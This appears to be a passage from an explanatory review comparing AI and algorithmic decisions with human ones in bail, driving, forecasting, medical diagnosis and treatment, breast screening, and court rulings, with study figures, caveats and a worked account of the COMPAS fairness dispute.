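The study's most quoted estimates cover all judges. Using the algorithm, the city could have jailed as many people as before and had 24.7% fewer defendants miss court, or jailed 41.9% fewer people with no more missed dates. These figures are less certain than the comparison between lenient and strict judges because they depend on estimating what jailed defendants would have done. Kleinberg and colleagues tested how much their results would change if jailed defendants were riskier than they looked, and still found substantial gains.

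Critics can object that judges have other aims. A judge may release a risky defendant because the defendant cares for small children, or jail one who will certainly appear in court but may attack a witness. The researchers tested part of this objection and found that the classifier could reduce violent crime and other harmful outcomes while also reducing racial disparities, but they could not put a value on everything a judge might properly consider.

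The recorded outcomes are also imperfect. Someone who missed court because his bus was late counts the same as someone who fled the state, and arrest records reflect where the police patrol as well as who commits crimes. The study is therefore strong evidence that judges misjudged who would miss court, but weaker evidence of how much better off the city would have been with the classifier. It also assumes that judges would follow the classifier's decisions. Only trials in real courtrooms can show what judges do when they are given a score.

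### Driving

Selective labels are less of a problem in driving, because researchers can count a driver's crashes however cautious the driver is. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes crash figures for its cars when they drive without a human driver. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles this way in five American metropolitan areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
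|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row compares about three Waymo crashes with the 58 that average drivers would have had over the same distance. Only 11% of Americans said they would ride in a self-driving car if it offered a 10% improvement, and the differences in the table are far larger than 10%.

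A comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers is fair only if both drive on similar streets. Waymo takes its benchmark from passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. Location matters because average drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and only 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's San Francisco cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than local drivers, but the reduction would be only 66% if they were compared with Phoenix drivers.

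The crash rates for AI and human drivers also need to use the same units. Waymo's figures count each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the human figures have to count vehicles too. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle for every 100 miles. Counting crashes instead of vehicles would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

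Robotaxi companies must report every crash with an alleged injury, whereas many human drivers don't report such crashes to the police. Waymo therefore raises the human injury crash rate, assuming that 32% of these crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate, instead of 82%.

Waymo's researchers have published their methods in peer-reviewed journals. An early paper covering 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 56.7 million miles and 11 kinds of crash, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

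Waymo has an interest in the result, so independent work is especially useful. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers. They read the companies' crash descriptions and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

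That result depends on how the researchers judged descriptions written by the companies. Only 64 driverless Waymo crashes met the standard over about 50 million miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) found that such descriptions can mislead. In 26 crashes, data on the point of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but an LLM reading the descriptions recognised only seven of these crashes as such. Some descriptions also left out an injury or an airbag deployment that the same report recorded elsewhere.

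If the IIHS researchers had overlooked half of the crashes that should have counted, Waymo's rate would double to 2.56, which is still 37% below the human rate. The advantage would disappear only if they had missed more than two-thirds of those crashes. Human drivers also fail to report some crashes, which makes the human rate look lower than it is and understates Waymo's advantage.

The results for single cities are less certain. IIHS found 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo's cars had driven little. Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes with injuries in San Francisco. The two studies cover different years, and IIHS also counted crashes in which nobody was hurt.

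Empty cars complicate the injury figures because a robotaxi on its way to pick someone up has nobody inside to get hurt. Jang compared fairly serious crashes and found that someone was injured in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Empty cars make crashes appear less harmful but don't change how often they happen. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes with an airbag deployment are down by as much as crashes with injuries, so empty cars can't explain most of the difference in injury crashes.

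Some critics object to comparing Waymo's cars with average drivers, a group that includes people in old cars and people looking at their phones. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports their view that the figures mainly show how well automatic emergency braking works. But by Waymo's account, such braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes. It would therefore prevent only about one crash in eight, too few to explain an 82% reduction. Waymo also cites an insurance study, still under review when Waymo described the results, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models.

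The objection that the human average includes distracted and drunk drivers is stronger. If careful, sober drivers had half as many injury crashes as the average driver, Waymo would have about 64% fewer than they do, rather than 82% fewer. The lower figure matters to a careful driver choosing how to get home, but a city deciding whether to admit robotaxis should still use the average.

Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, and roughly 37,000 people died on US roads in 2018, or about one death for every 80 million miles. At that rate, only three or four deaths would be expected over the distance Waymo has driven, so one more or fewer would change the result considerably.

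There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than average drivers on the same city streets. The evidence does not cover snow or freeways. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites. The evidence also comes from a service in which the software can request help from remote staff. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, cited by Infobae, says that overall safety figures can make traffic jams and minor incidents seem less important.

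### Forecasting

Forecasting contests meet several conditions of a fair test. Everyone answers the same questions before the outcome is known, and organisers then check the answers against what happened. They usually use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

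Crowd forecasts are hard to beat because averaging cancels out some individual errors. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searched the news and scored 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the crowd on forecasting websites (lower is better). AI soon improved, and in summer 2025 a system from the British start-up Mantic finished eighth among several hundred entrants in a contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus.

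The best individuals are even harder to beat. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares LLMs with the public and with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, the institute reported that superforecasters scored 0.081 (lower is better), while the best LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 and beat the public. A well-calibrated forecaster who was equally sure of every answer would get those scores by being right about 91% and 89% of the time, so the gap was already small.

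The institute extrapolated that LLMs would catch up with superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. GPT-4.5 is far behind current models, so its score is no evidence that superforecasters are still ahead in late 2026. If the trend has continued, the best systems should now be about level with them. But an extrapolation can't confirm parity. For that, researchers need new scores on questions that both sides answered at the same time.

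Claims that an AI system forecasts as well as people also depend on how it was tested. A system that can see the crowd's current forecast can match the crowd by copying it. Researchers who test a model on past events have to make sure that neither its training data nor its search results contain the answer. Forecasting contests usually ask questions that will have clear answers within months. A good score on elections and interest rates is weak evidence that a system can predict whether a particular tenant will pay her rent.

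### Outcomes that nobody predicts well

Some outcomes may be impossible for either people or machines to predict. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams of researchers tried to predict six outcomes for American children and their families when the child was 15, including school grades, material hardship and eviction. The teams had nearly 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The organisers kept some of the outcome data secret, so no team could fit its model to it.

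*Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results on a scale where 0 means no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction. The best models scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller than when predicting the average, and a score of 0.05 means it is less than 3% smaller. Simple formulas with four variables did almost as well as the best models.

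A larger dataset might give better results, since 4,242 families is few for modern machine learning. But more families would not reveal a parent's later illness, or a helpful teacher the survey never asked about. The contest did not include caseworkers who knew the families, so it can't show whether they would have done better. It does show that using a complex model and a great deal of data does not guarantee a useful prediction.

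Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) go further in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They examine software that predicts what will happen to individuals and uses the prediction to decide about them, for example in bail, hiring and child protection. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers defend this software by its accuracy, and often also by its fairness and efficiency.
2. Social outcomes are hard to predict, so the software is often wrong about individuals.
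3. It often predicts a stand-in, such as arrest instead of crime, for people unlike those in its training data.
4. Even an accurate prediction may not show which decision would help.
5. Better engineering can't fully remove these faults.
6. Such software therefore should not make important decisions unless its developers can show that it overcomes them.

One reply is that officials also find prediction difficult. A judge who decides on bail has to predict the future with or without software, and the New York study suggests that she often does so less accurately than the software. If so, forbidding the software because it is inaccurate would leave defendants with a less accurate prediction. This reply is convincing where the law requires a prediction and someone has compared officials and software fairly, but a developer who has measured only the software cannot rely on it.

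Another reply is that even weak predictions can be useful. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 families will be evicted in the next year, and a model picks out 100 families, 15 of whom will be evicted. A random choice of 100 would include about six. If the city offers free legal advice to the families on the list, it reaches about nine more who need it than a random choice would, and the other 85 lose nothing. If landlords use the same list to turn tenants away, 85 families are refused a home because of evictions that would never have happened. The objection to acting on weak predictions is therefore much stronger when the decision takes something away from people.

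Wang and colleagues could still ask why the city needs to predict anything. It could offer advice to every family whose landlord has sent an eviction notice. If 40 of the 60 families came forward in time, this rule would reach far more of them than the model would, and it would require no predictions. A fair test would have to compare the model with that rule as well as with the caseworkers.

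## Diagnosis and treatment decisions

Diagnoses are easier to test fairly than predictions of eviction or reoffending, because a patient's later records often show what was wrong with her. In several such tests, LLMs have done better than doctors. Fewer studies have followed patients whose care involved AI, and the results of those studies are mixed.

### Emergency patients

The best-known comparison is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, published in *Science* on 30 April 2026. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues gave OpenAI's model o1 the records of 76 real emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. At three points in each patient's care, o1 and two fully trained doctors each listed up to five possible diagnoses. The table gives the share of lists that included the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

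| | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Examination by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 diagnosed 51 patients correctly, while the two doctors diagnosed 42 and 38 correctly. By admission, o1 was correct for 62 patients and the better doctor for 60, and the differences were no longer statistically significant.

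The gap probably narrowed because the records grew. An early version of the study, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), reports that the records at triage contained little more than a nurse's note, the patient's complaint and her vital signs. By admission they also included the treating doctors' findings, assessment and plan, so a doctor who could not work out the diagnosis from the nurse's note might find it in a colleague's.

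Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing which came from o1. When asked to guess, one answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%, so they are unlikely to have favoured either side. But according to the early version, both graders were co-authors of the study and had established the correct diagnoses from the patients' full records. On a scale from zero to five, they gave the same score to only 54% of the lists, so what counted as very close was often a matter of judgement.

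The comparison is fair in that o1 and the two doctors read the same text, but none of them could see or hear the patient. The two doctors also practised internal medicine, not emergency medicine. The hospital admitted all the patients, so the study can't show how often o1 would suggest a serious disease in someone who could safely go home. A hospital would need to know that before using the model on everyone who arrives.

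In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield points out that the researchers did not analyse which patients o1 got wrong, so its errors might be concentrated among elderly people or those who don't speak English. Brodeur and colleagues note that emergency decisions are often less about diagnosis than about whom to treat first, where to send patients and what to do immediately.

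The model is also old. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and one of the researchers calls that "ancient history" in Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World E.R. Patients in a New Study*. A current model would probably score higher than 67% on the same 76 records. A higher score would still not show how well the model handles patients who are not seriously ill. Another of the researchers, Adam Rodman, doubts that o1 would have done as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*.

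### Rare diseases

A doctor may see a given rare disease once in a career or never, while an LLM may have learned from many published cases. *RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that combines the answers of several LLMs, and compares it with 23 doctors on 1,287 cases. Both the system alone and doctors who used it did better than doctors without help. Some patients reject AI because they think their case is too unusual for it, but a patient with a rare disease shouldn't assume that a general doctor will recognise it more readily than software would.

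The same system can also screen everyone at a first visit, but its results for this use look better than they would in an ordinary clinic. It caught 78% of the patients with a rare disease and wrongly flagged 6.5% of the others, and 82% of its flags were correct. However, about 27% of the cases in the data involved a rare disease, compared with an estimated 3.5% to 5.9% of the population. If 5% of a clinic's patients had a rare disease, a system with the same detection and false-flag rates would be correct in only about 39% of its flags.

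### Advice on treatment

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tests the advice that AI systems give on what a doctor should do after a correct diagnosis. The 2026 version of the test uses 100 cases based on real messages in which general doctors at Stanford asked specialists for help. The researchers listed 4,249 things a doctor might do in these cases, such as ordering a scan or starting a drug, and three doctors rated how much good or harm each would do. An LLM then checked each system's advice against the ratings. Its judgments agreed with doctors' judgments about as closely as the doctors agreed with one another.

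In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to an infusion of a cancer drug but wanted to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent another reaction.

Wu and colleagues focused on 20 recent LLMs and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. If a doctor had followed the advice and done nothing else, it could have led to severe harm in 2.9% of cases with the best system and 24.6% with the worst, compared with 37% if the doctor had done nothing at all. Even the worst system was better than no care, but no care is a low standard because most patients who cannot reach a specialist still have a general doctor.

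More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out an essential test. Omissions are hard for human reviewers to spot. A doctor can look up a dose she doubts, but she has to think of a missing test herself.

For each case, specialists also chose ten changes that did not affect the right treatment, such as an extra item of medical history. Every model did worse on the altered cases, though the clinical tools were affected less than the general LLMs. Two patients who need the same treatment might therefore get different advice because one mentions an old, unrelated illness.

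These percentages do not measure how often patients were actually injured. The marking was strict about omissions, often treating a step as left out if the system only implied it, but lenient about severity, counting an error as severe only if all three doctors rated it so. The differences between systems are more informative than any single figure, and they are large enough that "AI gives safe medical advice" could be a fair description of one product and badly wrong about another.

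### Doctors who use AI

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study of 101 American doctors, mostly in internal, family and emergency medicine. Each wrote treatment plans for six of the cases. They could use ordinary references and internet searches but no AI for two cases, a chat window to GPT-5.4 for another two, and any tool they liked for the other two. The researchers scored the plans for including the right actions and avoiding harmful ones, and gave a severe error 24 times the weight of a mild one.

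Doctors wrote better plans when they had access to AI, but these plans still scored lower than those of leading LLMs working alone. Doctors who used the AI sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case and often left out good recommendations it had given them. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4's advice to them, so the doctors also knew things the model had missed.

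The study is strong evidence that access to AI improves written plans, because it randomly assigned which cases each doctor handled with AI. It is weaker evidence that an LLM would treat patients better than a doctor. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, and a busy doctor may leave a two-week follow-up visit out of the written plan but still arrange it in practice. The instructions did ask both doctors and models to be complete, but a model can write a long plan in seconds.

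A hospital might try to catch omissions by having a second LLM review the first one's advice. Wu and colleagues found that this worked better when the models came from different developers than when a model reviewed its own work, though only by 2.6 percentage points. Some combinations did worse than a good model alone, especially if a weaker model gave the final advice. One would expect such a small gain if different LLMs make many of the same mistakes.

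### Members of the public

Unlike a doctor, a patient may not know which symptoms to mention to a chatbot. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, published February 2026) asked 1,298 British adults to imagine having the symptoms in one of ten written scenarios. Participants had to name the conditions they might have and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three LLMs or whatever they would normally use, which for most meant an internet search or their own knowledge.

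When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the LLMs, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than people without an LLM. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, compared with less than 44.2% for people using them, who did about as well as people without an LLM.

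Part of the problem was that users left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only some of them, and in nine of those the user never supplied the rest. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. On average, more correct answers were lost afterwards, when users failed to pick out the right suggestion. This was partly understandable, since only about a third of the conditions that the models suggested were correct.

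The models could also be erratic. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

These results come from August to October 2024, so they are out of date as a measure of how well chatbots help people today. Newer models may ask better questions and give clearer advice. The participants were also not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more carefully, or less. The study is still good evidence that a model can score far higher on complete cases than people score when they use it.

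Testing chatbots on simulated patients does not solve the problem. When Bean and colleagues had another LLM play the patient, the simulated patient named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than real people did. Its results also did not predict which scenarios people would find difficult.

### Patients in Kenyan clinics

Improving a written plan is useful only if it leads to better care. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a review of AI tools in general practice, found that only five of 11 studies reported any results for patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) measured such results in a large Kenyan trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without an LLM that commented on their notes. Clinical officers have a three-year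 diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, often with no senior colleague to consult.

Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. But the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 45% lower to 8% higher odds, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The researchers put this range at 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients.

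Expert reviewers were more likely to find clinical officers' written diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate when the officers had used AI. This did not lead to a clear difference for patients, perhaps because 98% of them did well anyway, which left little to improve, and because officers often ignored the AI's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, but officers followed only 195 completely and disregarded 232.

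The trial found no sign that AI caused serious harm, but it was too small to rule out rare harms. Seventeen patients without AI and 14 with it died or were hospitalized. The researchers estimate that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

An earlier paper, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed an LLM tool used in 16 Kenyan clinics. Doctors examined 1,469 records and found harmful recommendations in 115, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 other cases, the clinician's first draft contained a risk that was gone from the final notes. If the harms were equally serious, the tool removed more risk than it added, but it also exposed 67 patients to a danger that their clinician had not created.

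### Breast screening

The strongest evidence for AI in patient care comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women either to this arrangement or to one that used AI software. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software sent mammograms with a low or intermediate risk to one radiologist and those with a high risk to two, and gave radiologists information to help them find cancers.

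*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that using AI in screening reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. The number of cancers found also increased from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women, with no significant rise in false alarms.

A screening programme can find more cancers without helping patients if the extra ones would never have made them ill. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which screening misses and which are found before the next appointment or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12% fewer, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to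 count AI as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase. AI met that standard, but the result does not prove that it prevents interval cancers.

The two results also suggest that most of the additional cancers would not have come to light before the next screening. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Even a 35% fall would have been only about 0.6. Finding the additional cancers early may still save lives, which the expert panel considers likely because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. However, some may have been harmless, and the trial's published results do not cover deaths.

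In MASAI, software decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, and nobody checked whether those it sent to one should have gone to two. But a radiologist still read every mammogram. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a different way of keeping people in charge, used in a British study called GEMINI. Two radiologists or other trained readers first examined each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If they decided against recalling a woman but the software had flagged her mammogram, senior readers looked again and made the final decision.

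### Which medical decisions AI could make

The evidence for letting AI decide is strongest for narrow questions about images, where hospitals can test a system on thousands of cases and later learn who was ill. MASAI justifies letting software decide whether a mammogram needs a second reader, at least in programmes like Sweden's. It does not show that software could clear mammograms without any human reader. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* reports studies of that step, in which software cleared between 20% and 70% of mammograms as very low risk.

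Software can also clear chest X-rays without a radiologist. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* combined studies in which it handled an average of 42% of X-rays on its own and caught 97.8% of the abnormal ones. Among 1,000 abnormal X-rays, it would miss about 22, with a plausible range of 9 to 52. Radiologists in other studies caught between 53.6% and 95.5%, but they read different X-rays, so the comparison isn't fair. A hospital with a long queue would have good reason to try such a system if its radiologists first tested it on local patients and kept reading a sample of the X-rays it cleared.

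For diagnosis from written records and for treatment plans, the evidence supports using AI only as an adviser. A doctor who doesn't ask an LLM about a puzzling patient is probably missing useful suggestions. But the emergency study and NOHARM did not affect anyone's care, and in the Kenyan trial a clinical officer remained responsible for every patient. None of the three tested what happens when a patient receives an LLM's plan and no clinician adds what it left out. The case for relying on AI is stronger where patients would otherwise get no care, since even the worst system in NOHARM was safer than doing nothing. A trial there could compare AI advice with the long wait that patients face now.

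People at home have less reason to let a chatbot decide whether they need a doctor. LLMs from 2024 did not help people make that choice, and developers of newer models would have to show that ordinary users choose better with their help. Until then, someone with a sudden, severe headache should not stay at home just because a chatbot reassured them.

None of these studies tested AI on whether to operate, when to stop treatment or who should get the last intensive-care bed. Better diagnosis would help doctors with all of these decisions, but it cannot determine whether a longer life is worth more pain to a patient.

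## Decisions by courts, government agencies and employers

Judges, benefits officials and recruiters make decisions about people who may want a different result than they do, whereas a doctor and her patient usually want the same thing. People also often disagree about what the right decision is. Even if software could predict perfectly who will be arrested again, a court would still have to decide how much risk justifies keeping someone in jail.

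### A risk score for judges

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature or require a cash deposit first. A team that includes Kosuke Imai of Harvard University tested whether judges decide better with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring formula that dozens of American jurisdictions give their judges. The PSA uses age and criminal record to rate the risk that someone will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. Each jurisdiction also sets its own formula for turning these ratings into a recommendation.

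*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, reports interim results for 1,891 first arrests from a trial in which researchers randomly chose the cases where the judge saw the PSA. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, calls this the first randomised field trial of such a tool.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
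|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge agreed with the PSA's recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge required cash | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| PSA recommended cash | 36.5% | 35.3% |

Judges who saw the PSA agreed with it slightly more often, but they required cash from about the same share of people.

The researchers could not directly observe whether the decisions improved, because nobody knows what a person who had to pay would have done if released without paying. This problem is known as selective labels, and random assignment offers a way round it. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group, and the same unknown number in each would commit no crime if released on a signature. If judges without the PSA release 600 of these people on a signature and judges with it release 620, the PSA has spared 20 people an unnecessary demand for cash, whatever the unknown number is. Using this method,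 the researchers found that the PSA made no significant difference either to unnecessary demands for cash or to releases followed by a new arrest.

The PSA did not decide any cases alone, so its own record is harder to estimate. In 89 of the cases where judges did not see the PSA, they required cash from someone it would have released. Nobody knows how these people would have behaved if released, so the researchers calculated the best and worst results the PSA could have had. Even with this uncertainty, it would have required cash unnecessarily from more people than the judges did. The judges did better if an unnecessary demand for cash is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. Below that ratio, the data did not show which was better. The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an LLM from 2024, and it too was harsher than the judges, though current models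 might do better.

These results differ from those of the New York bail study, in which a classifier could have outperformed judges. The New York researchers compared the classifier and the judges at the same release rate, whereas the PSA recommended cash for about 36% of people and the Wisconsin judges required it from about 25%. Some of the PSA's extra errors therefore come from the county's cutoffs, which the county could change, and not from a poor ranking of defendants. This is clearest for violent crime. According to Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 version, only 5% of the people in the trial were arrested for a new violent crime. Even if the PSA had recommended cash for all of them, about 31% of all its recommendations would have been unnecessary demands for cash.

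The PSA was more lenient than judges in a similar trial in Utah (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026, *Triage Score*). Judges there make this decision from paper files without a hearing. In more than half of the cases where they did not see the PSA, they required cash although the PSA would have recommended release. The published counts imply that judges released 18% of people without requiring cash when they did not see the PSA and 24% when they did. Both states use the same risk ratings, so a claim that software is harsher or more lenient than judges has to specify the judges and the cutoffs.

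The PSA predicts what will happen if the defendant goes free without paying, but not whether requiring cash would help. Suppose two men each have a 40% risk of a new arrest if released without paying. Requiring cash would lower the first man's risk to 10% but leave the second's at 40%, perhaps because he would lose his job while he raised the money. Both get the same score, though the case for requiring cash is much stronger for the first man. The Wisconsin results have the same weakness, because cash counts as the correct decision for anyone who would otherwise have committed a crime, even if paying would not have prevented it.

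### Language models as judges

Judges also have to interpret the law, which is a task for LLMs rather than scoring formulas. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. Versions of the case differed in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed or conflicted with precedent. GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent but not on sympathy for the defendant, while the judges' decisions depended strongly on sympathy but not on precedent.

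In a 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave the newer GPT-5 a traffic accident case that 61 federal judges had decided in another experiment. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, compared with about half the time for the judges.

The models were more accurate than the judges if decisions should follow precedent regardless of sympathy for the defendant. By that standard, a judge who was swayed by sympathy made a mistake. There are good reasons for the standard. Landlords, employers and defendants need to know in advance how courts will apply a rule, and a judge may feel more sympathy for people who resemble her.

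The opposing view is that legislators cannot foresee every case, so a good judge sometimes has to depart from a rule to avoid an unjust result. Suppose a law lets landlords evict any tenant who pays after the fifth of the month, and a tenant pays on the sixth because she was unconscious in hospital. A model that strictly followed the rule would order her eviction, while many judges would look for a way to let her stay. A Washington Post column, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggests that the judges' response to legally irrelevant facts may show either fallibility or superior wisdom.

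Reading the law can settle part of this disagreement. If the law lets a court excuse late payment for a good reason, a model that ignores the hospital stay has misapplied it. If the law allows no exceptions, the model has applied it correctly, and the tenant's real complaint is against the legislators. That still leaves open whether judges should soften a clear but harsh rule themselves. The experiments cannot settle this, because they measured whether sympathy affected decisions, not whether it made them more just. A useful next experiment would vary the reason for sympathy, since departing from the rule would look like wisdom if judges did it for tenants who had been in hospital, but like bias if they did it for tenants of their own race.

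The experiments are also a narrow basis for replacing judges. The war crimes case had four versions, and only about eight of the 31 judges saw each one. Asking a model about the same case many times shows whether it is consistent, but not how it would handle other cases. Both cases had a legally correct answer, whereas many appeals reach a court because lawyers disagree about what the law requires. Posner thinks LLMs are unlikely to replace human judges soon, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

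### COMPAS and two kinds of fairness

The best-known dispute about software in courts concerns COMPAS, a program that rates how likely offenders are to commit another crime. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica examined the program's ratings of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk rating meant much the same for both groups, since about 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants who received one reoffended.

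Both calculations were correct. They can conflict because the groups reoffended at different rates, about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants in the data. A larger difference makes the conflict easier to see. Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 500 people in group A but 200 in group B will reoffend. A court could choose between two scores, each of which flags 70% of the people who will reoffend.

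| | Reoffenders flagged | Others flagged | Share of others flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 1, group A | 350 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 20% | 78% |
| Score 1, group B | 140 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 20% | 47% |
| Score 2, group A | 350 of 500 | 150 of 500 | 30% | 70% |
| Score 2, group B | 140 of 200 | 60 of 800 | 7.5% | 70% |

Score 1 has equal error rates, so people who will not reoffend are equally likely to be flagged in both groups. But a flag is much more likely to be correct in group A than in group B. Score 2 has equal predictive value, so a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups. But people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

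No adjustment can remove this conflict. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that the rates are tied together by a formula:

share of others flagged = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × s

Here b is the base rate, v is the share of flags that are correct, and s is the share of reoffenders flagged. If v and s are both 70%, the formula gives the share of non-reoffenders flagged as 30% in group A, where b is 50%, and 7.5% in group B, where b is 20%. If two groups have the same v and s but different base rates, the share of non-reoffenders flagged must also differ. The only useful exception is a score that produces no false alarms. The formula also applies to human judges, since it doesn't depend on who does the flagging.

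A court system therefore has to choose which inequality to accept. Those who favour equal error rates can argue that a person who will commit no crime should not be more likely to go to jail because others in his group will commit crimes. Those who favour equal predictive value can argue that a judge should be able to treat the same score the same way for everyone. Setting a different cutoff for each group can equalise error rates, but it means jailing one person and releasing another with the same estimated risk, because they belong to different groups.

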